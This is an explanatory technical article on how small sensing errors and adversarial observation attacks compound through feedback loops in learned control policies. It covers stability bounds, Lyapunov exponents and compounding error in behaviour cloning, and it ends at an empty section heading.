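# How small sensing perturbations compound through feedback loops in learned control policies

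## What does a sensing perturbation change in a feedback loop?

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. Researchers train such policies to steer cars, balance legged robots and play video games. Some policies learn by copying demonstrations, others by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. The policy and the system it controls form a closed loop, in which each action changes the system and the next sensor readings reflect that change. An observation perturbation changes the policy's input without changing the true state of the world. Sensor noise, a badly mounted camera or a person tampering with the input can cause one. Because the policy chooses actions based on its input, one small misreading can alter every state that follows.

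### Once round the loop

One example is the simulated car in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026). A network reads a front camera and sets the steering five times a second, while a separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph). The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has 0.668 m to spare on each side.

Suppose the car is exactly in the centre, and glare distorts the image so that it looks like one taken 20 cm to the left. The glare does not change the car's true state (position, heading, speed), but the policy steers right, which would be correct if the car were 20 cm to the left. A fifth of a second later, the car has travelled 1.8 m and points slightly to the right, and the camera takes the next image from there. The steering has turned an error in the data into an error in the car's heading, which remains after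 the glare goes.

A sensing perturbation affects the world only by changing the policy's action. If the policy has no memory and a false reading doesn't change its action, the perturbation has no effect. The perturbation also doesn't change the physics, so a given steering angle turns the car exactly as much as before. Someone who controls the observation can therefore only make the policy take actions that it would take in some other situation that looks similar enough.

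### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward is a number for each step, such as 1 for every step the car spends inside its lane.

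The return is the total reward over an episode, one run from start to end. Many methods discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Control engineers mostly minimise costs, while reinforcement learning maximises rewards, but *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as one problem with the sign reversed.

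The Q-function can be used to measure how much expected return a policy loses by misreading one observation. If the right action has a Q-value of 50 and the action the policy takes because of the glare has a Q-value of 48, the mistake lowers expected return by 2. That figure holds only if every later observation is clean, because a Q-value is the expected return when the policy behaves normally from the next step on.

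A plain MDP also assumes that the policy sees the true state. The standard extension, the partially observable MDP, draws each observation from a fixed probability distribution, which suits ordinary noise but not an opponent who picks the most damaging observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and introduced the state-adversarial MDP for that case.

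### How small is "small"?

Experimenters limit the size of a perturbation to a budget ε, measured in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry of the observation. The ℓ2 norm is the geometric length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every entry.

For an image, a common budget is 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows every pixel to change by one step at once, which nobody would notice. The choice of norm matters a great deal because it determines how the change can be spread across pixels. A typical network for Atari video games reads four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Changing all of them by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.66. An ℓ2 budget of 0.66 allows that change, but it also allows changing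 a single pixel by about two thirds of the range from black to white.

Robot readings come in mixed units, so experimenters normalise them first, usually by subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues allowed errors of up to ε = 0.075 on this scale, or 7.5% of each reading's standard deviation. For a hypothetical joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, that is an error of less than two degrees. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark, still uses 0.075 for Hopper, but allows 8/255 for a car-racing task played from images.

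Each of these budgets applies to a single step and resets at the next, so the perturbations can add up to 1,000ε over an episode of 1,000 steps. Some papers therefore also cap the episode's total at B.

### Noise, offsets and adversaries

Three kinds of perturbation can fit the same budget and do very different damage.

Random noise is the mildest sensing perturbation. The benchmark suite *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a fresh draw from a Gaussian or uniform distribution to each reading. If the noise averages zero, it pushes the car left about as often as right.

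Give the same distribution an average other than zero and the result is a persistent offset, such as a bent camera bracket would cause. A policy that keeps centring the car on a reading 20 cm out will settle 20 cm from the true centre and stay there. For errors in the steering itself, Ghalan and colleagues worked out what persistence does. A steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds turns the car by an amount proportional to T, and the sideways displacement is

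y = v²T²Δδ / 2L,

where v is the speed and L the wheelbase, here 3.005 m. They estimated, from the laps on which cars began to leave the lane, that an error survives about 1.85 seconds before the loop corrects it or the car departs. Over that time a constant error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 m. Over a single control step of 0.2 seconds it moves the car sideways by less than a centimetre. An error that changes sign every few frames mostly washes out of the path. This affected how they scored policies: when they judged each one by its single worst frame, they rejected policies that drove cleanly, so they switched to the average deviation along the road.

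Sensing errors in the field often look more like offsets than noise. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models a perception system's output as the true world plus an error term, and covers both missed detections and measurement noise. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) tested production lane-keeping systems on roads in Tampa and found that faint markings and low contrast with the pavement made the systems' perception less reliable. Worn paint can mislead a camera in the same direction frame after frame until the car has passed it.

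The third kind is an adversary, which at each step selects the most harmful perturbation the budget allows. This case is worth studying even when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose satellite positioning is slightly wrong, and use the adversary to represent the worst error the sensor could make. If a policy is safe against every error up to a given size, its designer does not need to know how the errors are distributed or whether they are correlated over time.

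Testing with random noise is a poor substitute for testing with attacks. An ordinary Hopper policy in their experiments scored about 3,168 points per episode with clean readings, 2,915 with random noise of size 0.075, and 734 under their strongest attack with the same size limit. Much of the gap can be explained by a linear example, in which a score adds up d inputs with equal weights and each input moves by ε. With random signs, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves in proportion to ε√d, whereas signs chosen to agree move it in proportion to εd. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy, the chosen change is 168 times as effective as the typical random one. Neural networks are often close enough to linear over short distances for the comparison to be useful.

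A worst-case test can also be too pessimistic. One of the policies that Ghalan and colleagues trained stayed in its lane in fog and at night, yet failed their worst-case test on the same road. The test let the strength of the fog or darkness vary between camera positions in the most damaging pattern, which no single drive in the simulator can produce. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a policy will fail in service, but passing is much stronger evidence that it won't, as long as the real errors stay inside the set the test covered.

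### Wrong readings and wrong pushes

Gu and colleagues separate disturbances to what the policy observes, to the action it sends, and to the environment. In the car, a worn steering motor that delivers less than the commanded angle perturbs the action. Wind and bald tyres are environmental disturbances. A gust applies an outside force, while bald tyres change the dynamics, meaning how the car responds.

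In all of those cases, the camera still accurately shows what happened. If wind pushes the car to the right, the next image shows it too far to the right, and the policy corrects. A false observation corrupts the evidence the policy would need to notice the problem. The mathematics also differs. In a robust MDP, an adversary chooses among transition rules while the policy sees the true state. With a sensing perturbation, the transition rule is fixed and only the observation of the state is false. Robustness to physical disturbances therefore doesn't establish that a policy can handle false observations.

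### What the attacker knows, and the first attacks

Finding the worst perturbation requires some knowledge of the policy. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and according to NIST its main purpose is to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

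Researchers already knew that tiny, deliberate changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) brought this kind of attack to control policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They tested policies that played four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN learns a Q-function and picks the action with the highest value, while TRPO and A3C train a policy that assigns a probability to each action.

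Their attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here x is the image and J is a loss that rises as the network moves away from the action it currently prefers. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This requires only one gradient calculation. It is the linear example with the signs chosen so that the effects of the small changes add up. The attack is computed separately at each step, without accounting for what happens later in the game.

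In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A change that small is about a quarter of one brightness step, so an 8-bit image file would round it away. The result is therefore better evidence of the networks' sensitivity than of what someone could do to a camera. DQN policies tended to be the most affected. A variant that changed a few pixels by a lot lowered scores even more for the same nominal ε, and in Pong it added a false ball below the real one.

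Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a policy they had trained themselves and applied them to a different one. These did less harm than perturbations computed on the target itself, and less still when a different algorithm had trained the target, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games. The researchers call both versions black-box, although in one the attacker knew the target's architecture and training algorithm, which NIST would now class as grey-box. They suggested that paint on a road might confuse a lane-following car in the same way, but they tested only games.

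Later results are less uniform. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked policies at budgets up to 0.05 and averaged the return over that range. In LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with eight readings, a DQN policy kept 79% of its clean return under the fast gradient sign method. A policy trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, kept 59% under a multi-step version of the attack. The two attacks used different norms, so these figures can't be used to rank the algorithms. In a highway-driving task, undefended policies kept 97% or more. One highway policy scored exactly 100% under every attack and every defence, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a policy that took the same action whatever it saw would get the same score.

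### Why a policy is not a classifier

In a feedback loop, a wrong action caused by a sensing perturbation helps determine the policy's next input. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph, so a tester can count its mistakes as separate events. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on continuous control, draws this contrast with supervised learning, noting that a perturbation can change the actions, future states and accumulated return.

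Counting wrong actions therefore measures something different from counting wrong labels. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is at the far side of the screen may have no effect, but the same move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Per-step robustness means that the action at a given state changes little or not at all under any perturbation within budget. Trajectory-level robustness means that the return, or the safety of the states visited, stays within a bound while the perturbations continue throughout the episode. A policy can lack per-step robustness and still have trajectory-level robustness if the loop corrects its mistakes before they matter. It can also fail without any single action that looks bad. *BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on robots that handle objects, found much larger accumulated shifts in failed episodes than in successful ones. The failures often came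 from gradual drift rather than one bad action.

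## When do small sensing errors grow, and when do they fade?

A misreading pushes the true state slightly off course, and the loop then either shrinks that displacement or enlarges it. A system with one state variable is enough to work this out exactly. Let x(t) be the distance from a target at 0. Without control the distance grows by 10% a step, much as a pole balanced on a cart leans further the more it already leans. The policy reads x with an error δ, never larger than ε, and pushes back in proportion to the reading:

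x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k(x(t) + δ(t)).

The constant k is the gain, meaning how hard the policy corrects. Substituting for u gives

x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)x(t) − kδ(t).

Each step multiplies the existing displacement by 1.1 − k and adds −kδ. Old errors fade if 1.1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which requires a gain k between 0.1 and 2.1.

### Three gains

Start each run at x = 0, so that every displacement comes from the sensor.

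With k = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.8. A constant error of ε moves the state by 0.3ε at the first step. The state then settles 1.5ε from the target, where the 20% shrinkage at each step cancels the 0.3ε that the error adds. No other sequence of errors within the budget pushes the state farther from the target.

With k = 2.0 the multiplier is −0.9, so the policy overcorrects and the state swings to almost the same distance on the other side. These swings largely cancel a constant error, and the state settles about 1.05ε away. An error that changes sign at every step adds to every swing, so the displacement grows from 2ε to 3.8ε to 5.4ε and approaches 20ε. Which pattern of errors is harmful depends on the loop. In the lane-keeping car that Ghalan and colleagues studied, errors that kept changing sign had little effect on the car's path.

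With k = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.05, and a constant error ε produces a displacement of (1.05ᵗ − 1)ε after t steps. The displacement is 0.05ε after one step, about ε after 15 and about 130ε after 100.

| Gain k | Change in action from one misreading | Multiplier | Constant error | Alternating error | Random noise of standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05ε | 1.05 | 130ε at step 100, still growing | 3.2ε at step 100, still growing | 21σ at step 100, still growing |
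| 0.3 | 0.3ε | 0.8 | 1.5ε | 0.17ε | 0.5σ |
| 2.0 | 2ε | −0.9 | 1.05ε | 20ε | 4.6σ |

The policy with k = 0.05 reacts least to a misreading at any single step, so it is the best of the three by per-step robustness. It is also the only one that loses control of the state. A policy responds to a false displacement just as it would to a real one, so a policy that barely responds to misreadings also barely responds when the state has truly moved. The k = 0.05 policy would fail after any physical nudge, even with a perfect sensor. A single misreading at the first step, followed by clean readings, leaves the state 6.3ε off at step 100.

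The last column covers noise that is independent from step to step and averages zero. The variances add, so in a stable loop the variance v satisfies v = (1.1 − k)²v + k²σ², and the standard deviation of x is

kσ / √(1 − (1.1 − k)²).

This expression is smallest at a gain of about k = 0.19. The worst-case displacement, k/(1 − |1.1 − k|) times ε, is smallest at k = 1.1, where the policy cancels the whole displacement every step and only the latest error remains. At k = 0.19, the worst case is 2.1ε, nearly twice the minimum of 1.1ε. So even in one dimension, tuning for random noise gives a different policy from tuning for the worst case.

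### Bounds for larger and nonlinear loops

For a linear system with many state variables, the multiplier becomes a matrix. With dynamics s(t+1) = As(t) + Ba(t) and a policy a = Ks, the loop is s(t+1) = (A + BK)s(t). Displacements die out exactly when the spectral radius of A + BK, the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

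When a loop has several variables, a displacement can also grow for a while before it fades. If two variables each shrink by 10% a step, and the second also adds ten times its value to the first at each step, both eigenvalues are 0.9 and the loop is stable. But a displacement of 1 in the second variable produces a displacement of about 39 in the first after ten steps, which then fades. A robot may fall over during that growth, even if it would eventually have recovered.

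Nonlinear loops have no single matrix, and the usual general-purpose tool is a Lipschitz constant. This is a number L such that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart one step later. If each misreading adds at most bε, the deviation after t steps is at most

bε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹),

which grows like L to the power t when L is above 1. *CMR* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots walking over rough ground, uses this argument to bound the return lost to observation noise. Its bound for an episode of H steps grows like H times L to the power H. The printed proof takes L from the dynamics alone, and in doing so drops a term for the policy's reaction to the displaced state. With that term the base is L(1 + M), where M is the policy's own Lipschitz constant, so the correct bound is looser still.

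Bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic to be useful. One reason is that they combine separate constants for the dynamics and the policy, which measure the size of a response but not its direction. In the loop with k = 0.3, the dynamics multiply a displacement by 1.1 and the policy subtracts 0.3 of it, so the real multiplier is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The bound ignores the minus sign and adds the two, giving L = 1.4. After 100 steps, the bound on the displacement is 3 × 10¹⁴ε, while the true worst case is 1.5ε. L must also cover the worst state and the worst direction, even if the trajectory rarely meets either. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) proves an exponentially growing bound for learned controllers and warns that it can make designs more conservative than necessary.

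The alternative is to study the closed loop as a whole. If its Lipschitz constant is some ρ below 1, the loop is contracting, and the distance between any two trajectories shrinks to at most ρ times its previous value at each step. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives this condition and allows a weighted measure of distance. The two-variable loop above doesn't meet the condition in ordinary distance, but it does if the second variable counts 1,000 times as heavily as the first.

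### Incremental stability

Classical stability theory mostly asks whether a system returns to one fixed point. That suits a balanced pole but not a running robot, which never comes to rest. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) contrasts it with incremental input-to-state stability, which compares pairs of trajectories. In the exponential version that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues use, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two trajectories x and x′, with inputs u and u′, satisfy

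‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σⱼ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ʲ‖u(j) − u′(j)‖,

where j runs from 1 to t − 1. The first term says that the trajectories forget their starting points. The second says that they forget each difference in input at the same rate. The constant C leaves room for temporary growth of the kind in the two-variable example.

To apply this to sensing errors, treat the misreading as an extra input. The policy takes the action π(x + δ), which equals the correct action π(x) plus a mistake u = π(x + δ) − π(x). If the policy has Lipschitz constant M, the mistake is never larger than Mε. Comparing the perturbed run with a clean run from the same start, and summing the geometric series, gives a deviation of at most

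Mε · C/(1 − ρ)

at every time, however long the episode. The factor Mε is the per-step part, how far one misreading can move an action. The factor C/(1 − ρ) is how much the loop accumulates. With C = 1, this reproduces the exact answers above: 0.3ε × 5 = 1.5ε for k = 0.3, and 2ε × 10 = 20ε for k = 2.0. For k = 0.05 there is no ρ below 1, and the bound does not exist, however small M is. When the condition holds and the reward changes smoothly with state and action, the bound on lost return grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

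*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), which applies this definition to policies copied from demonstrations, calls the exponential version essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. Most machines could satisfy it only within some region. Suppose the motor in the one-variable loop cannot push harder than 1. At x = 10 the system moves outward by 1 per step, which is the most the motor can cancel, so no action can bring the state back from beyond that point. A sensing error whose effect the loop would normally hold at 1.5ε is harmless if 1.5ε is well inside this region. Otherwise, the state drifts outward gradually until the system abruptly loses control.

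### One wrong action at a critical state

A small sensing error can also cause harm without growing gradually, if it leads to a wrong action that changes what happens next. For example, a car that misses its turn is on a different road a few seconds later, and perfect sensing from then on does not undo the mistake.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues showed that a small perturbation at step 84 of a Pong game changed the policy's action from up to down and lost the ball, while one at step 25 had no effect on the score. They used the gap between the policy's preferences for its most and least preferred actions as a measure of how much the choice of action mattered, and perturbed the image only when the gap was large. Across five Atari games, this lowered the score as much as perturbing every frame, with about a quarter as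 many perturbations.

Later attacks needed even fewer steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one perturbed step was enough in the driving simulator TORCS and two were enough in Pong and Breakout. In their driving example, the attack's predictive model found no worthwhile attack at step 36. At step 64, it found a wrong action that would leave the car dangerously far from the centre of the road by step 67. Because the attacker could choose which wrong action the policy took, the result shows how much one action can matter, but not how small a sensing error could cause that action.

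Researchers call such states critical. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rates criticality from 0, where every action leads to the same expected return, to 1, where the choice of action makes a large difference. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) gives narrow doorways as an example. Critical states are not always obvious. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even on a straight, empty road, one sharp turn of the wheel can put the car into a wall. For sensing errors, whether that road is critical depends on the error budget ε. If no misreading within ε can make the policy turn sharply, the risk of hitting the wall does not make the road critical for those errors.

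An exact formula covers both drift and branching. Let V and Q be the value functions of the policy with clean readings. If a perturbed run visits states s₀, s₁, … and takes actions a₀, a₁, …, the expected return it loses is the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

Each bracket is the expected reward lost by taking that one action and then behaving normally. The values of successive states cancel in the sum because Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected V(sₜ₊₁), leaving only V(s₀) minus the rewards collected. The formula accounts for drift because its states are those of the perturbed run. An early mistake may cause no loss by itself but move the system to states where later mistakes cause larger losses.

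The formula also shows how a perturbation can change many actions with little or no effect on the return. Suppose that in an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, a wrong action lowers the return by 0.001 at 990 of the steps and by 5 at the other ten. Wrong actions at all 990 steps then lower the return by 0.99 in total, which is less than the loss from one wrong action at any of the other ten. A feedback loop can also keep wrong actions from affecting the reward. In the loop with k = 0.3, a constant misreading changes the action at every step, but if the reward falls only when the state is more than 2ε from the target, the return is the same as with a perfect sensor.

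Reducing the perturbation budget ε affects drift and branching differently. While the loop stays roughly linear, halving ε halves the displacement caused by drift. At a fork, a smaller error does the same damage as before if it still flips the action, and none if it doesn't. Averaging over many episodes can hide this difference, because losing a few games can give the same mean score as doing slightly worse in every game.

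### How quickly do trained policies diverge?

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Lyapunov exponents to measure which kind of loop deep reinforcement learning produces. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. A tiny gap between them grows or shrinks like e^(λt). In the linear one-variable example, λ is the natural logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value, which gives about −0.22 for k = 0.3, −0.11 for k = 2.0 and +0.05 for k = 0.05. A loop with more state variables has one exponent for each. If the largest exponent is positive but their sum is negative, nearby trajectories separate exponentially while remaining within a limited region, and the loop is chaotic.

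They trained policies on seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The three simple tasks were steering a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up from below. The other four were making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run. They used SAC, a similar algorithm called TD3, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on imagined runs. For each policy, they displaced the state by 10⁻⁴ in every direction and tracked the gaps between the displaced and original runs for 1,000 steps, rescaling the gaps every ten steps to keep them small. They averaged over 20 starting states and trained each policy three times.

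SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all produced chaotic loops in all four walker and cheetah tasks. In the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents, so a displaced state returned to its old course, but Dreamer V3 gave slightly positive ones. A controller that took no action had an exponent of zero in every task, so the instability came from the policies. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the exponent was 0.16 per step. At that rate, a gap of 10⁻⁴ doubles about every four steps and reaches 1 in under 60 steps. In a separate demonstration with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different runs after about 50 steps.

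A policy could earn high returns and still be chaotic. Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of a possible 1,000 at balancing the pole, although the exponent for its state was positive. Its trajectories circled unpredictably within a small region where the reward was high, and when Young and Pugeault computed an exponent for the reward sequence, it was negative. In the walker and cheetah tasks, both exponents were positive, and a single small displacement sometimes cut the total reward sharply, even though the policy performed well on average.

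One remedy is to penalise divergence during training. In a test with Dreamer V3, the model generated three possible futures from each state, and the training loss included the variance among them. The largest Lyapunov exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, but it became negative only for the point mass. It fell slightly in the walking task, from 0.161 to 0.141, and rose from 0.015 to 0.024 for the pole swing-up. Returns mostly held up, although the cheetah's dropped from 738 to 675.

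### From displaced states to false readings

These exponents describe how a displacement of the true state grows or shrinks when every later reading is accurate. A false reading displaces the state by changing the action, so the exponent applies only after that has happened. If the exponent is positive, the effects of one brief misreading can then keep growing long after the sensor has recovered.

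A negative exponent does not guarantee that sensing errors will have little effect. The loop with k = 2.0 has a negative exponent, yet an alternating error still drives it to 20ε, because the exponent leaves out how strongly the policy reacts and how errors accumulate when the sensor is wrong at every step. The exponent is also an average over a whole run, so a brief critical moment hardly affects it. Finally, it applies to infinitesimal gaps, while a budget such as 0.075 standard deviations is small but finite.

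Young and Pugeault also tested false readings by adding Gaussian noise to every observation in six of the tasks. Dreamer V3 scored better with the penalty than without it in four of them and about the same in the other two. However, these gains do not closely match the changes in the exponents. Walker Stand had the largest fall in its exponent, from 0.169 to 0.065, but no clear gain in return under noise, while the pole swing-up gained under noise although its exponent had risen. Part of the benefit may come from another effect of the penalty, perhaps that it trains the policy to seek out states its model can predict. A test with random noise also does not establish how the policies would perform against an adversary.

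### Work since 2024

The same two researchers returned to the problem with a different remedy. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trace the chaos to reward functions that leave much of the state unconstrained. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy has no reason to control how the arms swing. Their method trains a policy as usual, records 128 runs and keeps the one with the highest reward as a reference. It then fine-tunes the policy with a new reward,

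1 / (1 + κ²d²),

where d is the distance between the next observation and the point that the reference run reached next from its most similar moment, and κ sets how fast the reward falls off. Because d covers every observed variable, the policy now has a reason to control all of them.

For SAC policies on six walker and humanoid tasks, the largest exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56. On Humanoid Walk it fell from 0.192 to 0.003, which lengthens the doubling time of a small gap from under 4 steps to about 200. Returns rose or stayed within a few per cent of their original values. The paper also claims a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, another common algorithm, but its figures show the exponent falling by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 in five tasks and rising slightly in the sixth. PPO had also failed to learn the humanoid tasks, scoring under 90 out of 1,000, and its exponents there were already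 low. Because a robot that has fallen and lies on the floor moves predictably, a low exponent means little without the return.

None of the fine-tuned exponents was negative. They may be close to the lowest possible for robots that move across open ground. If the policy does not read the robot's absolute position, a shift along the track neither grows nor shrinks, so the largest exponent cannot go below zero. The exponents can also be compared with a threshold set by the discount factor, γ. Young and Pugeault's 2024 paper cites a proof by Wang, Herbert and Gao that a smooth system's return can become a jagged, fractal function of the policy's parameters once the largest exponent exceeds −ln γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The same threshold applies to a displaced state, because discounting then shrinks later rewards by 1% a step and cannot offset gaps that grow faster. All seven ordinary Dreamer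 V3 exponents were above the threshold, and five of the six fine-tuned SAC exponents were below it.

Young's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, brings both methods together. Young concludes that learned policies often make their feedback loops chaotic, and describes the training penalty as an adjustable trade-off between performance and predictability. De Priester and Sanfelice (2026) suggest a milder view in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the ordinary discounted objective already gives a form of stability in deterministic tasks that involve bringing a system to a target set. A policy close enough to optimal steers the state into a neighbourhood of the target. This neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the policy's approximation error goes to zero and the discount factor then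 approaches 1.

The two findings are compatible. Dreamer V3's pole stayed near the upright position, as a proof of this kind would suggest, but moved chaotically there. For a task like balancing, staying close to the target usually matters most, and the chaos is at most a minor problem. The proof is less reassuring for walking, where the target set may fix the torso's height and speed but leave the legs free, and where a trained policy may be far from optimal. Stability in walking may have to come from the training itself. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note a lack of stability analysis for learned humanoid walking policies. They study the stability of reinforcement learning guided by a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired motion that the controller can always reduce.

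In larger models too, a success rate can hide changes in behaviour. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Perturbing the camera, the robot or the sensors often changed the motion substantially, even in runs that completed the task. The perturbations that lowered the success rate most also tended to change the successful runs most, so a change in how a robot succeeds may be an early sign that it is closer to failing.

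## Why do policies copied from demonstrations drift?

Vision-language-action models learn mostly by imitation. A person performs a task many times while a computer records each observation and the accompanying action, and a network then learns to predict the action from the observation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on those pairs. It suits skills that are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. It also warns that a low prediction error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee closed-loop success, because that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will meet.

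Demonstrations rarely cover the situations that a policy's own mistakes lead to. For example, a good driver's recordings show a car near the middle of the lane. If a policy trained on them steers slightly too far left, it soon reaches a position the driver never occupied. The network has to extrapolate there, so its next error may be larger. Researchers call this compounding error.

### Learning errors and misreadings

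Write π* for the expert's policy and π̂ for the copy. If the true state is x and the copy reads x + δ, its action differs from the expert's by

π̂(x + δ) − π*(x) = [π̂(x) − π*(x)] + [π̂(x + δ) − π̂(x)].

The first bracket is the error from imperfect learning, and the second is from the misreading. The machine responds only to their sum, so both errors pass through the same feedback loop. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists noisy sensory inputs among the causes of drift, along with too few demonstrations and delayed control signals.

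If the expert's loop is incrementally stable, the bound from the previous section keeps the copy near the expert's path as long as this sum stays small at the states the copy visits. The budget ε and the copy's Lipschitz constant limit the second bracket everywhere, but training makes the first bracket small only near the states the expert visited, and it may grow as the copy moves away from them. A sensing error that the expert would recover from can therefore push the copy to states where its learning error dominates.

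### Why counting mistakes works only for discrete actions

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, compounding is fairly mild. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) recounts Ross and Bagnell's classic 2010 result that the extra cost of a cloned policy grows at most with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability p at each step along the expert's path, and each step costs between 0 and 1. At worst, the first mistake adds a cost of 1 to that step and every later one. Over H steps, the expected extra cost is at most p(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or about pH²/2. With one mistake per thousand steps and an episode of 100 steps, this bound is about 5 out of a possible 100.

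This argument applies only if the copy matches the expert exactly most of the time, and a copied steering angle never does. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie give an example in which the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples n grows, yet the probability that its action differs from the expert's stays at 1. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies when this works. But rounding also introduces action error, which can compound.

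### An exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that continuous actions can be far worse, even under assumptions that look favorable to the learner. The expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise. The machine is stable both under the expert's control and when left alone, so displacements die out exponentially. But the learner doesn't know the dynamics, and it can't try out its policy or query the expert further.

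There are families of such tasks on which a learner can reproduce the expert's actions on demonstrated states to within a small error e. On at least one task in the family, however, any learner that returns a "simple" policy pays an extra cost of at least a constant times

1.05ᴴ · e

over H steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. More demonstrations reduce e, but to make up for another 100 steps, the learner would have to reduce it 130-fold.

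A simple policy here is a smooth function of the present state, possibly with added noise whose distribution is the same in every state. The bound applies however the policy was learned, whether by behaviour cloning, by reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings, or by inferring the expert's reward without further trials. It does not cover policies that change abruptly, use memory or a clock, or vary their randomness with the state. For a broad class of smooth policies with state-dependent randomness, a weaker result has been proved: the cost either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than e as demonstrations accumulate.

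If the machine may be unstable when left alone, as a balanced pole is, the bound becomes 2ᴴ · e, up to a constant ceiling, for every learner that has only the expert's demonstrations, whatever policy it chooses. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to roughly 1 after 20 steps. The proof requires many state variables, at least 43 for an episode of 100 steps, so it doesn't rule out learning to balance a single pole. Both bounds concern the worst task in a family, so they rule out a general guarantee, but a particular robot may do much better.

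### Two machines that look the same

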